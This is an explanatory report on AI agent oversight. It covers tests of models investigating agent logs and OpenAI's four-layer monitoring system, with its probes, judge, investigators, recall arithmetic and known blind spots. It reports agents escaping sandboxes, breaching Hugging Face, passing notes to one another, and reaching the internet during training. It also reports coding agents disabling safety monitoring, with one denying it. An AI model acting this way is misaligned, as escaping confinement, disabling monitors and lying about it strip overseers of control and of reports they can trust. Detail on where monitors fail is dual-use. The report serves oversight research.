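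Claude Opus 5 did best with an average of 51.5%, although an older Claude model took over during some of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.6% and GPT-6 Astra 38.4%. More time considerably helped some models, including Sol, whose score rose from 29% with ten minutes to 48.6% with two hours. But Astra did worse with two hours than with 30 minutes.

These scores can understate how much the models found, because the scoring gave no credit for a finding that a report covered only halfway, and the length limit forced models to leave things out. When the researchers allowed 5,000 words, Astra's coverage of the findings rose by six percentage points, so part of its problem was choosing what to report. The logs also lacked the agents' private reasoning, which METR had. The models might do better with narrower questions, such as whether a particular agent had shared a credential, but the researchers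 did not test this.

OpenAI's models were less likely than others to conclude that the agents came from an AI company. To test whether models protected their own developer, the researchers changed the names in the logs to make the agents look like Anthropic's. They found no statistically significant sign of such protection. The weakness still matters for a company that uses an OpenAI model to investigate its own agents, because the model might overlook the possibility that those agents were responsible.

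### OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI has since built AI investigators into its regular monitoring. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 29, 2026) describes a system with four layers, numbered 0 to 3. Each layer uses more computing power on fewer cases than the one before.

Layer 0 consists of activation probes, small classifiers that read the numbers inside a model as it works. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI set them to catch as much as possible, even at the cost of false alarms. A random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag also goes to the next layer. This sample adds little direct protection. If the probes have 90% recall and the next layer recognises every deviation it receives, the combined recall is

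0.90 + (0.10 × 0.05) = 0.905

The sample is more useful for estimating what the probes miss. If reviewers examine 5,000 of 100,000 unflagged items and find two real deviations, the full set probably contains about 40.

Layer 1 is a judge model that reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. Monitoring starts at this layer, without the probes, for training runs of the most advanced models and for all internal use of Codex. In these cases, the judge checks the trace at the end of every turn and whenever the agent compacts its context. OpenAI is also moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes, since one turn can last much longer than that.

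Checking at compaction is useful because the summary may remove one of the agent's limits. But Diario TI reports that the judge gets the same context the agent had when it acted. If an earlier summary dropped the manager's ban on editing records, the ban may be missing from the judge's context too.

The investigating agent in Layer 2 could catch this, because it can read the agent's transcripts from before and after compaction. It can also check the purpose of an evaluation and run code in an isolated environment to examine evidence. OpenAI uses a security investigator to look for events that may need immediate action, such as an escape from a sandbox, and an alignment investigator to look for behaviour worth studying even if it isn't urgent. Gradual drift might warrant the alignment investigator's attention long before it became a security concern.

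For sensitive work, Layer 3 compares the transcripts with outside evidence such as network logs, system records and earlier incidents, so the system depends less on the agent's own account. Help Net Security reported in October that OpenAI's coding agents had disabled safety monitoring during routine tasks and that one had denied doing so.

The security investigator then decides whether to alert a person. High-priority alerts usually reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes, and some critical alerts pause the work automatically. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*, the company announced a rule in August that requires responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a high-priority alert is false. This reverses the default from June 27, when responders needed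 a reason to stop the evaluation.

Each extra layer can dismiss real cases as well as false alarms. If each of three successive layers passes on 90% of the real deviations it receives, only about 73% reach a person. Monitoring also takes a lot of computing power, which OpenAI estimated in August at about 20% of the amount used to run the monitored models.

OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring to address the gap in coverage in July. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the system now monitors all internal Codex traffic and every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. For other models more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, it covers most but not all work. In training runs, the monitors' flags still don't affect the model's rewards.

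### A replay and a live alert

OpenAI tested the new system on the recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face incident. It would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes this would have left enough time to stop them.

This replay gave the monitor behaviour that had already happened, so unlike the July test, its result didn't depend on whether an agent would misbehave again. But OpenAI had expanded the system in response to the same incident, so the replay was an easier test than an unfamiliar attack would be. Diario TI notes that nobody outside the company has published a validation of the result. METR's investigation doesn't provide one, because it examined what the agents did, not how well OpenAI's monitors worked.

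The 30 minutes are also counted from the sandbox escape. Agents had been leaving each other notes since May, and the figure doesn't show whether the system would have recognised those notes as a warning. A replay also can't show how people would have responded to the alert. In June, responders let the evaluation continue even after they had traced the activity to the message board.

During a training run in September, a model exploited a fault in the network's address system and reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Business Today points out that the team could investigate while the run was still under way. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its most advanced models for 11 days while it strengthened the isolation, and resumed training on October 1.

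In this case, the monitor caught behaviour that nobody had selected for a test, and people acted on its alarm. However, it did not prevent the escape, and the account comes from OpenAI. One success also can't establish the monitor's recall, because OpenAI's count would not include undetected escapes. To estimate recall, OpenAI needs checks that don't depend on the monitor's alarms. Its October post includes audits of current internal traffic and simulated attacks, which can serve this purpose if the auditors find cases the monitor missed.

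SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic's and Meta's models, like OpenAI's, broke into real systems during cybersecurity evaluations, all run by the security firm Irregular, which has begun to publish detailed reports. The number of incidents a company discloses is a poor measure of how well it monitors its agents, because a company with better monitors may find more incidents, and one that publishes little may appear safer than it is.

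Customers can't assume that OpenAI's internal response covers their agents. OpenAI has adapted its monitoring for some outside uses of its most capable models, but NDTV Profit reports that flagged cases don't routinely go to its human reviewers. Where the system supports it, monitoring can pause a conversation and give the user information to review. Business customers can also have alerts sent to their own security teams. If the invoice agents run overnight, the customer needs someone on duty who can read the alert and stop a payment, or software that holds the payment until morning.
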